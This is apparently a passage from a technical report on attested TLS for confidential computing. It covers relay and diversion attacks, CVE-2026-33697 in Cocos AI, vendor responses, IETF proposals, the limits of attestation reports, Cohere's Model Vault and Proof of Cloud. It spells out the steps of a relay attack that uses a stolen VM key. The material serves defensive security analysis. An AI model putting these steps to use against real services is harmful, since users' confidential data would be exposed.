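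Clients can make the diversion attack harder by also checking an ordinary certificate. The certificate identifies the service and the attestation evidence describes what it runs, so the attacker has to break into that particular service. *Using Attestation in Transport Layer Security (TLS) and Datagram Transport Layer Security* (Sheffer, Mihalcea and colleagues, 2026) recommends this combination for regular applications. The combination offers less protection against a dishonest service, because whoever controls a domain name can normally get a certificate for it and point the name at any machine.

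### Relay attacks and the seven bindings

*Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) describes a second analysis, which started from a protocol with diversion already fixed. The analysis used ProVerif, a program that assumes encryption and signatures are unbreakable and searches for sequences of messages that defeat a security goal. The attacker in such a model can read, alter and redirect all network traffic. This method finds flaws in a protocol's logic but not programming mistakes. The model covered only connections in which the server identifies itself but the client does not.

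The team tested seven ways of binding evidence to a connection, and none prevented relay attacks. The first four each put one value into the attestation report: the random number that every TLS client sends, a separate random number for attestation, a value that TLS can derive at the start of the handshake, or the server's public key. The other three combine these values.

Cocos AI's combination of a random number and the public key fails as follows:

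1. The attacker intercepts the client's first message and forwards its random number to the genuine VM.
2. The VM returns a certificate that contains a genuine report.
3. The attacker passes the certificate to the client and signs the handshake with the VM's private key, which the attacker has stolen.
4. All the client's checks pass, and it starts sending data that the attacker can decrypt.

This works because TLS 1.3 uses the certificate's key only to sign the handshake. The client and server agree on a separate secret for encryption, and nothing in the report depends on it. A stronger binding would tie the report to that shared secret or to the encryption keys derived from it. According to Miladinovic and colleagues, no existing implementation achieved even the weakest of these bindings. If the report contains only a random number, the attacker can present their own key to the client instead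 of stealing the VM's.

The attack requires stealing the key, which is difficult. *CVE-2026-33697* (2026), an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), lists physical access, side channels and attacks like Spectre as possible methods. Cocos AI creates a new key for every connection, so the attacker would have to extract it before the client timed out. Someone able to do that could perhaps take the user's data directly, although a short key is easier to leak than the data.

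The attacker might also be able to guess the key. Sardar and colleagues point to a flaw in AMD's Zen 5 processors, which could return poor random numbers while reporting success. Software that relied on those numbers could create predictable keys, although nobody has shown this in an attested TLS product.

### Affected systems and the vendors' replies

CVE-2026-33697 covers Cocos AI versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2. The researchers reported the problem in October 2025, and the vendor acknowledged it that December. Other projects responded in the summer of 2026.

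| System | Response |
|---|---|
| Cocos AI | Advisory on 23 March; new design in version 0.9.0 |
| Contrast, from Edgeless Systems | Advisory on 29 July; still vulnerable in the researchers' view |
| Sample code from the Confidential Computing Consortium | Archived on 22 July |
| Privasys | Advisories from 3 September; moved attestation to after the handshake |
| Meta's private AI processing | Still vulnerable in the researchers' view |

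The security firm Trail of Bits had audited Meta's system without finding the relay attack, which suggests that even a careful review can miss this kind of flaw. Miladinovic and colleagues note that the audit did not use formal methods.

CVE-2026-33697 has a severity score of 7.5 out of 10, compared with 5.9 for Fabricked and 4.0 for Staleus. Sardar and colleagues conclude that attested TLS is one of the weakest links in confidential computing. The scores are poor evidence for that conclusion because they understate the severity of hardware flaws that require administrator rights, and an attacker may need such a flaw to steal the TLS key. The researchers' list of 14 published entries also makes the problem look broader than it is, because three describe the same Cocos AI flaw, seven concern Privasys, and one concerns Contrast's failure to detect substituted container images.

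*The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, by Anjuna, which has a competing product, correctly argues that the researchers broke one way of building a protocol, not the hardware or remote attestation itself. But a customer who relies on a vulnerable protocol is still exposed, even if the hardware is sound.

### Repairs and the IETF's work

*Beyond the Identity Crisis* (Oina and Miladinovic) describes the new Cocos AI design. The client and the VM complete a normal TLS 1.3 handshake, then the client sends a random number over the encrypted connection. Each side combines that number with the session's secret keys to derive a value, and the VM includes a hash of this value and its public key in the attestation report. A relay attacker has one session with the client and another with the VM. The two sessions produce different values, so the client rejects the report.

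This repair should stop relay attacks, but on its own it does not stop diversion with a stolen attestation key. The attacker's machine has a real session with the client, so it can derive the right value and sign it with the stolen key. The client still needs a certificate or another way to identify the server.

A sound protocol still depends on the client's checks. In August 2026, Cocos AI published two more advisories, each scored 9.1. One describes a verifier that could accept an AMD report with missing binding data.

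The IETF's Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (SEAT) working group is developing a standard. One proposal, described in the IETF's *SEAT* minutes from November 2025, sends the evidence after the handshake through an existing TLS feature called exported authenticators. The proposal's latest listed version is dated 19 September 2026. Sardar, one of its authors, knew of no attacks on this approach in April, but a formal proof was still in progress.

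Sheffer and colleagues propose keeping the evidence inside the handshake and binding it to the server's public key and a hash of the first two messages. They expect this to prevent relay attacks. Sardar and colleagues disagree, because the binding contains no secret shared by the client and server. Sheffer and colleagues say their design needs formal validation. Their approach has a practical advantage, since applications would not have to change and would know the result as soon as the connection opened.

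Sardar and colleagues also proposed a fix within the handshake, but it changes an existing TLS message. An early version of the IETF group's charter ruled out such changes.

*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) describes a different approach, in which the server attests the public value that it contributes to the shared secret. During attestation, a gate on the client holds back everything after the first message, including any user data, and discards it if the attestation fails. The TLS software stays the same.

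### What a valid report does and does not support

Even after the client has solved the connection problem, a valid report from the right session shows only that a key certified by the manufacturer signed these start-up measurements and this firmware version. If the report includes the verifier's random number, the signature is also recent. The measurements are reliable evidence of what software the machine loaded only if the processor and firmware worked correctly, as the forged measurements in Mior and DDRop show.

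Several other conclusions do not follow:

| A valid report does not show that... | Reason |
|---|---|
| The code is free of bugs or harmless | A hash identifies the code but does not evaluate it. |
| The state after start-up is unchanged | An exploit can alter a running program without changing its measurement. |
| The server is in a particular building | The report can identify the processor, but not its location or owner. |
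| Nobody has stolen the signing key | A thief's signatures are identical to genuine ones. |
| The TLS key is secret and hard to guess | The processor signs the hash of the key without checking how software created it. |
| A given model produced a given output | The report describes a virtual machine, not an answer. |

Intel's run-time registers help somewhat with the second point, but AMD's SEV-SNP has no equivalent and measures only the launch. For the third, a customer could use a list of approved processors, but someone trustworthy has to supply it. Revoking a stolen key helps only after someone discovers the theft.

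The last point matters to a customer who pays for a large model and suspects that the provider has substituted a cheaper one. The measured software may load the weights after start-up, and the measurement then does not cover them. The serving program could hash the weights as it loads them, then sign each answer together with that hash, using a key bound to the attestation report. The customer would still have to trust the program to hash the weights it uses, and would need its source code to check that it does.

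The same caution applies when AI agents attest themselves to one another. Sardar and colleagues stress that evidence of an agent's technical state does not prove that it has the right permissions, that anyone is responsible for its actions, or that people can still intervene.

### Source code and reproducible builds: Cohere's Model Vault

A customer can use a measurement only if they know which value to expect. In September 2026, Cohere, a Canadian AI company, added confidential computing to Model Vault, a service that gives each customer a dedicated deployment of Cohere's models. The service combines an Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP virtual machine with NVIDIA GPUs in confidential mode. Cohere says that neither it nor the cloud provider can see customers' data (Kerner, 2026, *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*).

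Intel's attestation service holds the expected measurements and can confirm that a virtual machine matches the configuration that Cohere, Intel and NVIDIA approved. A match rules out an unapproved change by the cloud provider, but the approved software could still record prompts, so the hash alone proves very little to a customer who wants protection from Cohere.

Cohere plans to publish the full serving stack as open source so that independent auditors can check that it does not log, export or leak data. This would be an improvement, but auditors also need a reproducible build to check that the published source produces the hash. Ordinary builds are often not reproducible, because compilers and packaging tools insert dates, file paths or other details that vary between computers.

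The same applies to everything else inside the protected region, including the operating system and drivers. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Microsoft's Azure cloud, where some confidential VMs contain a paravisor, a layer of software between the guest's operating system and the hypervisor. Before Microsoft introduced an open-source version called OpenHCL, customers could not build the paravisor themselves and compare its hash with the one in the report. NVIDIA's CUDA software presents a similar problem for AI workloads, since an auditor can hash the closed parts but cannot read their source.

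An audit also covers only one version. Auditors have to review the changes in every update, or customers are again accepting the company's word.

Manoj Govindassamy, who directs Cohere's work on serving models, says every inference returns an attestation report. Kerner finds it unclear whether verification happens for every request or only when the environment starts. Frequent reports would help customers notice a firmware change or a move to another machine, but not an attack on the running program.

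### Proof of Cloud: tying a virtual machine to a data centre

Proof of Cloud tries to establish where a confidential VM is running. It combines the processor's attestation with a second signature from a trusted platform module (TPM), a security component that records what a computer loads at start-up and can sign that record. Rezabek and colleagues' strictest version is for a customer who rents a whole physical server:

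1. The cloud provider issues a certificate for the server's TPM, which identifies the server as one of its own.
2. The TPM records the server's firmware and start-up software. Intel's Trusted Execution Technology extends this record to the hypervisor.
3. The server gives the confidential VM a virtual TPM. Its signing key works only while the host's recorded state matches the approved one.
4. The VM supplies both an Intel TDX quote and a signed record from the virtual TPM.
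5. The verifier checks both signatures and compares the measurements in the two records.

The comparison is meant to stop an attacker from pairing a quote from a machine at home with a TPM record from a real data centre. The two technologies group their measurements differently, so software inside the VM may have to process the TPM's log before the values match. Many machines start the same virtual firmware, so its measurement is not distinctive enough on its own. The method therefore also needs Intel's run-time registers, which is why it does not yet work on AMD's processors.

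Rezabek and colleagues built a prototype on Google Cloud servers with Intel TDX and describe its performance overhead as minimal. The extra steps happen at start-up and during attestation, so they should not slow a model while it answers requests. The researchers also formally prove that the design binds a VM to its location even if the host's software is malicious, as long as the components they trust behave correctly.

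Those components include the data centre. Besides trusting Intel for the processor, a customer has to trust the cloud provider to guard its servers and to issue TPM certificates only to machines in its buildings. Rezabek and colleagues argue that a provider that physically attacked a customer would lose more in reputation and future revenue than it could gain. That is plausible for a large cloud company and an ordinary workload, but less convincing if a government orders the provider to cooperate or one technician stands to profit from stealing a valuable model.

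Proof of Cloud protects well against diversion to a machine outside the data centre, because an attacker with a stolen Intel key also needs a TPM record that leads back to the provider's certificate. It protects less well against diversion within the same cloud, where an attacker may be able to rent a similar server. To rule that out, the verifier also has to confirm that the machine belongs to the service or check the service's own certificate.

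It addresses physical attacks indirectly, by letting a customer insist on a guarded building, but an interposer that an insider installs there does not change the TPM's record. The approach also does not help with weights on a customer's own premises, where the customer guards the building.

A relay attack can also succeed against Proof of Cloud, because the genuine VM in the genuine data centre would supply both records. If the attacker had stolen that VM's TLS key, the client could verify the location correctly and still send its data to the attacker. Proof of Cloud therefore also needs a binding to the session's secret keys. *TEE Anchor* (2026), a similar design that proves which organisation a machine belongs to, is meant to stop both physical and relay attacks. But it assumes that stealing the TLS key requires a physical attack. NVD also lists side channels, some of which an operator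 can exploit through software alone.
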